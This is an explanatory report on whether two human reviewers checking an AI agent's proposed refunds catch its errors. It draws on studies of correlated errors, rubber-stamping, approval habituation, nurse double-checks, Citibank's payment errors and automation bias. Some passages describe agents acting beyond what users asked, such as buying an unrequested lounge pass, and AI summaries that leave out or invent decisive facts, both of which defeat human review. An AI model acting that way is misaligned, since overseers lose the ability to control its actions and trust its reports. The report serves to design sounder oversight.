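Some evidence comes from researchers who screen summaries of studies for literature reviews. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, cite a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If a pair misses a study only when both screeners exclude it, pairs with independent errors would miss 1.8%, and the small difference implies an error correlation ρ of about 0.06. Given the trial's margin of error, ρ could be anywhere from roughly zero to about 0.25.

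Cymek's data give a similar result, with a ρ of about 0.07. The pairs found slightly more letters than two independent solo inspectors should have, apparently because the people in the pairs happened to do better individually. Based on their own individual scores, they should have found about 73% together if their mistakes were independent, but they found 71%. In both studies, people worked from the original material without seeing each other's answers. The mistakes of two refund reviewers who read the same write-up by an AI agent could easily be much more correlated.

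Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have used nearly the same formula for more than forty years. In their standard method, THERP, the chance of failing at a second task after failing at the first is a + (1 − a)k, where k is the ordinary chance of failure and a is the degree of dependence. THERP's "high dependence" level sets a at 50%, which matches ρ = 0.5. But *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the original handbook gave no documented basis for its levels and recommended revising them.

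Yang and Park estimated a from students operating a simulated reactor, and it ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and each pair was two different actions by the same operator, not two people checking one action. So the 50% level is a convenient convention, and the shop can't use it to determine its own ρ.

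There is far more data on AI reviewers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Openly available models from different families had an average "latent" correlation of about 0.6. This is the correlation between the scores assumed to lie behind the votes, and it is higher than ρ. At a miss rate of 20%, it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37, and 5 of the shop's 50 bad refunds would get through.

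When Li and Hai asked the same model again, the typical latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers barely reduced the losses. A company that lets an AI cast one vote would gain almost nothing by having a second copy of the same model cast the other.

### Split votes and other rules

The voting rules differ in what they do with cases on which reviewers disagree. Two independent reviewers would divide the 1,000 proposals like this:

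| | Bad refunds | Good refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both approve | 2 | 857 |
| They disagree | 16 | 90 |
| Both reject | 32 | 2 |

If both reviewers must approve, the shop refuses all 106 split cases, including 90 valid claims. If either reviewer can approve alone, the shop pays all 106. It then pays 18 bad refunds, 16 from the split cases and 2 that both reviewers approved, and refuses only about 2 good ones. This rule stops fewer bad refunds than a single approver would, because the second reviewer can approve a bad refund that the first rejected. The same happens with a single approver if the agent can resubmit a rejected request to someone else.

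A two-of-three rule in effect sends split cases to a third reviewer, who approves 20% of the 16 bad refunds among them and rejects 5% of the 90 good ones. This brings the total number of bad refunds paid to about 5 and good refunds refused to about 7. The shop pays bad refunds at a rate of 3m²(1 − m) + m³ and refuses good ones at a rate of 3r²(1 − r) + r³.

| Rule | Bad refunds paid, of 50 | Good refunds refused, of 950 | Total mistakes |
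| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Both of two, independent | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Both of two, ρ = 0.5 | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Two of three, independent | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Either of two, independent | 18 | 2 | 20 |

With these figures, a two-of-three vote leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single approver, and the third reviewer needs to see only about 106 of the 1,000 cases. Correlation weakens this rule too. If all three reviewers share one judgement in half the cases and judge separately in the rest, the shop pays about 8 bad refunds and refuses about 27 good ones. The calculation needs an assumption like this because ρ for each pair isn't enough to determine the result for three people.

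If all three people vote and each has a veto, a refund needs all three approvals. The shop would then pay fewer than one bad refund on average but refuse about 135 good ones.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how much agreement a committee should require when stricter rules reject more good projects and looser ones accept more bad projects. Li and Hai extend this kind of analysis to correlated voters and prove that the best number of required approvals never falls as wrong approvals become more costly or more bad proposals arrive. So a shop that faces a wave of fraud has a reason to move from two of three to two of two, even if its reviewers are just as accurate as before.

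### Condorcet's jury theorem

People sometimes defend group decisions with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

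The theorem explains why the two-of-three rule does so well in the table, since the shop's reviewers are right more than half the time on both good and bad refunds. It doesn't support a two-reviewer vote, because it applies to majorities. When two reviewers disagree, there is no majority, and the shop's rule is to refuse the refund.

The difference grows as the company adds reviewers. If n independent reviewers must all approve, bad refunds pass at a rate of mⁿ and good refunds at a rate of (1 − r)ⁿ, and both rates fall towards zero as n grows. With r = 0.05, ten reviewers would refuse 40% of valid claims and fourteen would refuse more than half. By contrast, a large enough panel deciding by majority would get nearly every case right under Condorcet's assumptions.

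But unanimity has an advantage on cases that fool most reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 70% of refunds backed by a particular kind of forged photograph. A majority of three would approve 78% of them, which is worse than one reviewer, because Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting increases errors when each voter is usually wrong. Requiring approval from both of two reviewers would let through 49%. The case for unanimity is therefore stronger than the averages in the table suggest for a company that worries mainly about skilled deception.

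The independence assumption is the weakest part of the theorem. *Jury Theorems* says that secret ballots don't guarantee independence, because voters may share misleading evidence, a way of thinking about the problem, or a hot and noisy room. Li and Hai show that when errors are correlated, a majority's error rate stops falling at some level above zero, however many voters join. Under their formula, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, a very large committee is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

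### When two reviewers do no better than one

So far, each reviewer has been as careful in a pair as alone. If people relax because they know a colleague will also check, their miss rate rises to some higher value, q. The second vote stops reducing wrong approvals once two relaxed reviewers together miss as much as one careful reviewer did:

(1 − ρ)q² + ρq = m.

Suppose a single approver misses a share m = 0.2 of bad refunds. When two reviewers must both approve, each may be less careful and miss a larger share, q. If their errors are independent, the pair loses its advantage over the single approver when q² = m, which means each reviewer misses about 45% of bad refunds. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the advantage disappears at about 31%. With ρ = 1, the pair does worse than a single approver if the reviewers are any less careful than that approver would be.

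Reviewers could reach a miss rate of 45% by skipping only about three cases in ten, if they approve the skipped cases unseen and miss 20% of the bad requests they check. The shop would then pay 10 bad refunds, the same as with one approver, but refuse about 65 good ones instead of 48, so adding the second reviewer would increase the total number of mistakes.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people relax this much. In their experiment, 36 people supervised a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system made 144 decisions that participants could check against raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who believed a partner was responsible for the same checks averaged 85 each.

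Lone workers left 22% of decisions unchecked, so by the break-even formula, the gain from independent partners would disappear if each partner left 47% unchecked. Each actually left 41%. Pairs checked an average of 125 decisions, counting any that at least one member checked, and left 13% unchecked. Lone workers checked an average of 112. Because that difference wasn't statistically significant, Cymek and colleagues conclude that relaxation can cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, though, the result is also compatible with a useful gain. The automation never made an error, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many mistakes they caught.

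Adding even more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. If each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

A later pair of experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include automation failures. People in pairs who expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. If the shop's reviewers became less careful by the same proportion, each would catch 60% of bad refunds instead of 80%. Two of them would let through 8 bad refunds if their mistakes were independent and 14 if ρ = 0.5, compared with 10 for a careful single approver. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance,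 each found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

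## Rubber-stamping by one or both reviewers

A company's records can show two approvals for a refund that nobody examined, because the software only records that two people clicked "approve". With the invented figures above, the second vote stops reducing wrong approvals once each reviewer approves about three cases in ten without examining them.

A wrong approval doesn't by itself show that a reviewer was rubber-stamping, because people who examine a case can still miss what is wrong with it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. Peer reviewers normally write a report on what they read, so it's unlikely that most of them skipped the paper. Training or better evidence would help a refund reviewer who reads every file but can't spot a forged photograph,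 but it wouldn't help much with a reviewer who never opens the file.

### Too many requests

The best data on people approving an AI agent's actions come from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a bad request by having a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of bad requests would together stop about 25% of them, or about 10% if each caught 5%.

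Anthropic published these figures to support making an automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Permission requests also interrupt programmers during other work, whereas judging refunds is a refund reviewer's job. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people can be much more critical when they have something substantial to read. A reviewer who gets three refunds a day, each with a full case file, may behave more like someone reading a plan.

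Some people turn off approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some users accept that risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. At a refund desk, the equivalent would be one of the standing approvals that AWS warns about.

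In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

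Yu and colleagues think habituation (paying less attention to something familiar) is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and would have had less to criticise, so it's unclear from the study how much of the change was carelessness.

People also approve bad requests when they have only a few to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants approved those seven 40% of the time and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The 40% includes a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome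 and 88% of participants approved. Without it, the approval rate was 32%. Fatigue seems unlikely to explain these approvals after only 18 decisions.

### Rare errors, time pressure and incentives

The better the agent is, the fewer bad refunds its reviewers see. If one proposal in 200 is bad and a reviewer judges ten a week, the reviewer sees a bad one about every 20 weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and concludes that the cost of checking can rise as the AI becomes more accurate. Anthropic's result fits this, since each tester met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But the testers also had many requests to answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity and volume. How strongly rarity affects refund reviewers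 is unknown.

Most of the evidence on time pressure is self-reported. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of the rule that two nurses must check certain medicines. In one survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workload as obstacles, and 85% named interruptions. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, spent 230 hours observing three English children's wards and found interruptions everywhere.

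In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), software practitioners said that time pressure affected how closely they checked their AI agents. The study did not measure how many errors they missed because they were in a hurry, but it suggests that a company should expect the worst reviews on its busiest days.

A reviewer may also have little reason to reject anything. Rejecting the $4,800 refund could mean writing an explanation and dealing with an angry customer, while approving it takes it off the queue. If the approval was wrong, the shop may find out months later or never. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The closest experimental evidence is the earlier finding that people in pairs stayed careful when they expected feedback on their own performance, but it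 doesn't show how a penalty for wrong approvals would affect reviewers.

### Reliance on a colleague and deference

Two reviewers can each feel less responsible because the other is also checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The first reviewer may expect the second to catch anything serious, while the second may assume the first has already looked. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, people checked fewer decisions when they believed they had a partner.

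Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 30% said that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, 15% said they sometimes did so themselves, and 28% said the check was often a superficial routine. Yet 94% were convinced that the double-check, as their own unit performed it, was beneficial. So a company can't learn much about whether its second vote works by asking reviewers if they believe in it.

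Schwappach and colleagues also describe a study by O'Connell and colleagues of nurses who switched from double to single checking. The nurses opposed the change beforehand, but a year and a half later they said checking alone made them feel more accountable. This doesn't show whether they made fewer errors.

Hiding the first vote stops the second reviewer from copying it, but reviewers can still be tempted to rely on a colleague because they know somebody else is checking.

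A reviewer may also notice that something is wrong and still approve the refund out of deference to the other reviewer. Zhao and colleagues' review includes an interview study of 19 nurses in New Zealand, which identified junior nurses' reluctance to challenge senior ones as an obstacle to double-checking. In an Australian study in the same review, senior nurses who skipped checks made new graduates less likely to do them. Both studies were qualitative, so neither measures how many errors get through because of deference. Hiding the first reviewer's name and vote is a simple precaution. If the refund desk can't do that, it could have the junior reviewer vote before the manager.

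### Two-nurse medication checks

Hospitals offer the most direct evidence on what a compulsory second check does in ordinary work. In one study from Zhao and colleagues' review, Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital over 22 weeks in 2016. Observers shadowed the nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. Another member of the team, who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked, then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Apart from wrong timing, the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's medication policies as an error.

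The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy required the two nurses to check separately, without telling each other what they expected to find. They did so for 36 doses, or 1%. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), the second check was a primed review, meaning that the first nurse shared information, such as the name of the drug, that might influence the second. The remaining 231 doses got an incomplete check or none. For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague for a check, and they did for 416.

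Two randomised experiments were more favourable to double-checking. Schwappach and colleagues cite an older comparison in hospital wards that found fewer errors when two nurses checked, though the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses to single-checking or double-checking in a simulation with planted errors.

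| Comparison | With a double-check | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney, double-check required | 41% of doses had an error | 42% of doses had an error |
| Sydney, double-check optional | 26% of doses had an error | 34% of doses had an error |
| Older randomised trial | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses |
| Randomised simulation | 7 of 21 pairs caught planted errors | 2 of 22 pairs caught planted errors |

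*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of varying quality, only three of them randomised. Zhao and colleagues report that it found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. Of the three studies it rated good, one found a significant benefit, one found none, and one reported only how often nurses did the check.

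The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Westbrook and colleagues found about 72 errors per 100 doses where the hospital required a double-check, which is more than 200 times the rate in the older trial. Many of those errors may have been departures from policy that both nurses regarded as normal, so the second nurse would have been unlikely to object to them.

Almost every double-check in the Sydney study was primed, so the study provides very little evidence about independent review. It does show that a detailed written policy wasn't enough to make the checks independent.

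The comparison groups differ too. The two experiments assigned nurses or wards to a method, but in Sydney the only comparison for the required double-checks was the 231 doses for which nurses hadn't followed the rule. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the Sydney results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The simulation was also small, and its result depends on a difference of five pairs.

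The benefit of optional checks is harder to interpret, because nurses who ask for help may be more careful anyway. They may also ask a colleague to check a particular dose because they have a doubt about it, which leads the colleague to pay attention. The Sydney data fit this second explanation but can't confirm it. If it is right, a refund reviewer who asks for a second opinion on a suspicious photograph would get a better check than one who forwards every refund above $2,000.

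Other simulations show in more detail how double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check but caught none. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't recognise it as wrong. In Douglass and colleagues' experiment, the second nurse sometimes reassured a first nurse who had rightly expressed concern.

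Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne to prepare an opioid for a fictitious patient. The scenario contained four errors, including an expired drug and a wristband with the wrong name. Between 55% and 63% of the pairs caught each error. The typical pair carried out only one of the seven elements of a proper double-check. This shows that two people may skip most of a required procedure even while assessors are watching, but the exercise had no comparison group of people working alone, so it can't show what the second person added.

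### What a low rejection rate means

A company that suspects rubber-stamping will probably look first at how often each reviewer rejects a refund. A rate near zero is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. If a share b of proposals is bad, a reviewer with miss rate m who wrongly rejects a share r of good proposals has an overall rejection rate of

b(1 − m) + (1 − b)r.

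With the earlier figures (b = 0.05, m = 0.2, r = 0.05), the reviewer rejects about 9% of proposals. If the agent improved until only one proposal in 200 was bad, and clearer case files reduced wrong rejections to 1%, the same reviewer would reject only 1.4% while still catching 80% of bad refunds. Someone who rejected 9% of refunds at random, without opening a file, would match the rejection rate in the first example but miss 91% of the bad ones.

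Anthropic's 97% approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve nearly all of them. The experiment with the dangerous command is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, because every tester who approved it was wrong.

Rubber-stamping can mislead a company that uses past approvals to decide how far to trust its agent. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If reviewers approve 500 refunds in a row without reading them, the record looks the same as it would for an excellent agent. A manager might then raise the threshold from $2,000 to $5,000 based on votes that contain no information about the refunds.

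Rejection rates are more useful when the company assigns cases at random. Two reviewers then receive a similar mix of good and bad refunds, so if one rejects 9% of 1,000 cases and the other 1%, they almost certainly judge refunds differently. To find out which of them is right, somebody has to re-examine a sample of the refunds, including some that both reviewers approved. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, since a reviewer can meet it by refusing valid claims.

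### Planted test cases and review times

A planted test case is a request that the company knows is bad and slips into the normal queue. The furniture shop could copy an old claim, replace the photographs with pictures of a different sofa, and send it to both reviewers. The payment software must block the refund even if both approve it. Anthropic's experiment avoided this risk by changing only the text testers saw, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it.

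This method measures the miss rate directly, but it takes many cases. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 planted refunds, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. With 20 misses in 100 cases, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%. A small refund desk would have to combine results from several reviewers or wait a long time before judging anyone.

Test cases can also show whether reviewers miss the same bad refunds. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted bad refunds, about 4 should get past both of them if their errors are independent, and about 12 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Ordinary refund records can't easily show this overlap, because the shop may never learn about a bad refund that both reviewers approved.

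Planted cases show only whether reviewers catch the faults the company thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every wrong amount may still miss forged photographs. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, for example if the fake customers have no order history. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. A company could similarly tell its staff that test cases exist without saying when they will arrive.

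Reviewers would also see bad cases more often, which might help them stay alert, and feedback afterwards might teach them something. There is little evidence of lasting improvement. Participants in Hannou and colleagues' study rated their training 9.2 out of 10, and 73% reported learning something, but the study didn't test whether they caught more errors later.

Review times are easier to collect than test results, but they mainly expose the worst cases. Nobody can examine a long complaint and six photographs in four seconds, for example. The software has to record when the reviewer opened the file, because the time between request and answer also includes waiting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the reviewers may have had longer queues.

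A reviewer can spend a long time on a check and still do it badly. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each measured check, so short checks are unlikely to explain why the required checks showed no clear benefit. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident, and some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. A refund reviewer could likewise open every photograph without comparing the sofa with the model on the order.

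A fast review can still be careful. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. If review times fall after the shop improves its case files, the reviewers may be just as careful as before.

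### Fewer cases, written reasons and rotation

Sending reviewers fewer cases should help if volume is the cause. Anthropic's experiment suggests that it sometimes is, because testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only 5% later. But even the early rate was low. In Yan's study, one group judged all 18 actions, while a second group judged only ten, including all seven that went too far, and an AI handled the other eight. The second group had fewer decisions to make and a much larger share of bad requests, yet it approved 46% of the bad ones, compared with 40% in the first group.

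By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian hospital units, found that those which double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. The units reported their own errors, and the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between them. Units with no double-checks showed no significant increase, which would be strange if fewer checks caused more errors. The result is a weak reason to keep every check, but it does show that selective checking has no clear record of success in hospitals.

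A shop can also reduce the work within each case. Zhao and colleagues describe Dutch hospitals where barcode systems complete five of the seven checking steps by comparing the scanned patient and medicine with the electronic record. Nurses there said this saved time and made double-checking easier. The automatic checks against the shop's order database reduce the reviewers' work in the same way, leaving them to judge the photographs and the customer's account.

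Requiring written reasons makes it harder to approve a case without looking at it, provided the form asks for details that reviewers can find only in the evidence. "Which photograph shows the damage, and how do you know it is this sofa?" is a better question than "Reason for approval?", which a reviewer can answer with "looks fine" every time. The shop should require reasons for approvals as well as rejections, because otherwise rejecting a refund takes more work than approving it. None of the studies discussed here tested this remedy on refunds. Peer reviewers already write detailed reports and still miss major errors, so requiring reasons probably helps the shop detect empty reviews more than it improves weak ones.

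The evidence for training and reminders is modest. In Zhao and colleagues' review, reminders, education with feedback and barcode-supported audits led nurses to do more of the required checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. The evaluations also measured whether nurses performed the check, not whether it caught more errors. In peer review, a meta-analysis of randomised trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that interventions aimed at reviewers improved review quality by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect.

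Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine long runs of approvals by the same reviewer, but they tested neither idea. In their data, approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, so bringing in new reviewers might restore some strictness. It would also remove people who had learned which mistakes the agent tends to make. For the furniture shop, rotation also breaks up pairs in which one reviewer has got used to trusting the other.

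Pairing people from different jobs may be more useful than moving similar people around. In the Lausanne simulation, 75% of the physician pairs noticed the patient's documented allergy, compared with 47% of the pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants. But 69% of the nurse and assistant pairs caught the expired drug, compared with 46% of the physician pairs. A furniture specialist and someone from finance might complement each other similarly if each examines the whole case.

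## Two reviewers misled by the same screen or AI recommendation

Two reviewers can read every file carefully and still approve the same bad refund if they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose the furniture shop shortened its claim period from 90 days to 60 in September, but both reviewers were trained with a guide written in June. A customer then claims 75 days after delivery. Both reviewers compare the delivery date with the guide's 90-day limit and approve the refund. A third reviewer trained with the same guide would do the same. The remedies for rubber-stamping wouldn't help, because both reviewers examined the case and could give honest reasons for their votes.

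### Citibank's accidental repayment of Revlon's loan

Something similar happened on a far larger scale at Citibank on 11 August 2020. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders behind a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it sent them almost $900 million more. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, takes its account of the mistake almost word for word from the trial judge's findings of fact.

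Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest that had built up so far. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and staff would direct the principal, the roughly $894 million Revlon still owed, to a "wash account" that keeps the money inside the bank.

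Citibank required three people for such a transaction. The "maker" entered the payment, the "checker" reviewed it, and the "approver", a senior manager in Delaware, made the final check. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. In this report's terms, the maker was the proposer and the other two were reviewers, so Citibank was using a two-reviewer vote.

By default, Flexcube sent money out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker entered it only under "principal". According to the bank's manual, all three fields were necessary, but the maker, checker and approver all believed that one was enough, so the entry looked right to the checker. When the checker emailed the approver for final approval, he said that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and the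 approver agreed.

When the checker released the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm whether to continue. The warning didn't include the amount. The checker clicked "yes". The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker would have expected the same warning for a correct transaction.

Comparing the amount Citibank had received with the amount it was about to send would have exposed the mistake. Revlon had sent $7.8 million for the interest earlier that afternoon, and roughly $900 million was about to go out. Anyone who compared the two amounts could have seen the problem without knowing how the three fields worked. Looking more carefully at the "principal" field would only have confirmed what all three people already believed.

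Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to Courthouse News' *Citibank wins $500 million at Second Circuit*, but others refused, and in 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could keep about $500 million. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back to the trial court. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't entitled to repayment at the time. The appeal changed who had to bear the loss but left the account of how the error happened essentially unchanged.

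### A $280 credit entered as $81 trillion

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, describes how it happened. A sanctions filter had blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. Staff cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so the bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, and the employee failed to delete them.

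A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and traced it to the payment. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Three people also handled the Revlon payment, but the third looked at the same entry as the other two and shared their belief about it. In 2024 the third employee looked at balances, where an extra $81 trillion stands out even to someone who has never seen the backup screen. This doesn't prove that the third employee caught the error because of the different source, since the report gives no reason why the checker missed such a huge number, and the checker may simply not have looked.

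The third employee's check was also a detective control, which works only if the company can still undo the payment. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that, according to Citi, other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. Still, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, the bank processed a wrong amount of at least $1 billion ten times in 2024 and 13 times in 2023, and recovered the money each time. Those figures don't include errors that a checker caught in time, so they can't show how often the second check works.

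A furniture shop can't copy the balance check directly, because a wrong $4,800 refund wouldn't stand out among the day's other payments. It needs a record in which that refund would look wrong, such as the delivery company's damage report or the warehouse's record of what the customer sent back. A reviewer who starts from the warehouse record might find that the shop never got the sofa back, even if the agent's proposal is internally consistent.

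### One AI-written summary for both reviewers

When an AI agent prepares a refund, it may also write the summary that both reviewers read. Suppose the summary of the $4,800 claim mentions a cracked frame and a request for a full refund, but leaves out the customer's later message accepting a replacement sofa. Both reviewers might read the summary carefully and still approve the refund.

A summary can also contain an invented fact, such as a note from the delivery driver confirming the damage. This is easier to catch than an omitted message, because a reviewer can look for the note in the delivery record. An omission leaves the reviewer with no statement to check, so someone has to find it by reading the customer's messages without using the summary to decide which ones matter.

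In the earlier invented example, each reviewer misses 20% of the 50 bad refunds when working from the full evidence, and the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose that for 10 of the 50, the summary omits the only sign of trouble. Anyone who reads only the summary approves all 10.

| Who reads what | Bad refunds paid, of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| One approver, summary only | 18 |
| Two reviewers, both summary only | 12 |
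| One approver, original records | 10 |
| Two reviewers, one summary and one original records | 4 |
| Two reviewers, both original records | 2 |

Two reviewers who both work from the summary do slightly worse than one approver who reads the original records. Giving the originals to just one of the two recovers most of the benefit. The figures depend on how often the summary leaves out something decisive. A shop could estimate that rate by comparing a sample of summaries with the complete files.

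### How often people follow wrong AI advice

Both reviewers may lean toward payment because the agent has already recommended it, even when they can see the original records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable people are for the result.

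One of the clearest measurements comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

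| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If two inexperienced radiologists had judged such cases separately, both would have been wrong about 64% of the time, and two very experienced ones about 30% of the time. This can happen even when neither knows what the other thinks, because the same suggestion pushes both towards the same answer. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a refund desk, though. It compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. A good agent would also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

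Training doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

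Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Both averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the other cases.

Companies often plan to send people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, where wrong advice is especially common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such test questions, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. When people saw the AI's likeliest answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but no better on the ones it had got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers to these questions more often than not.

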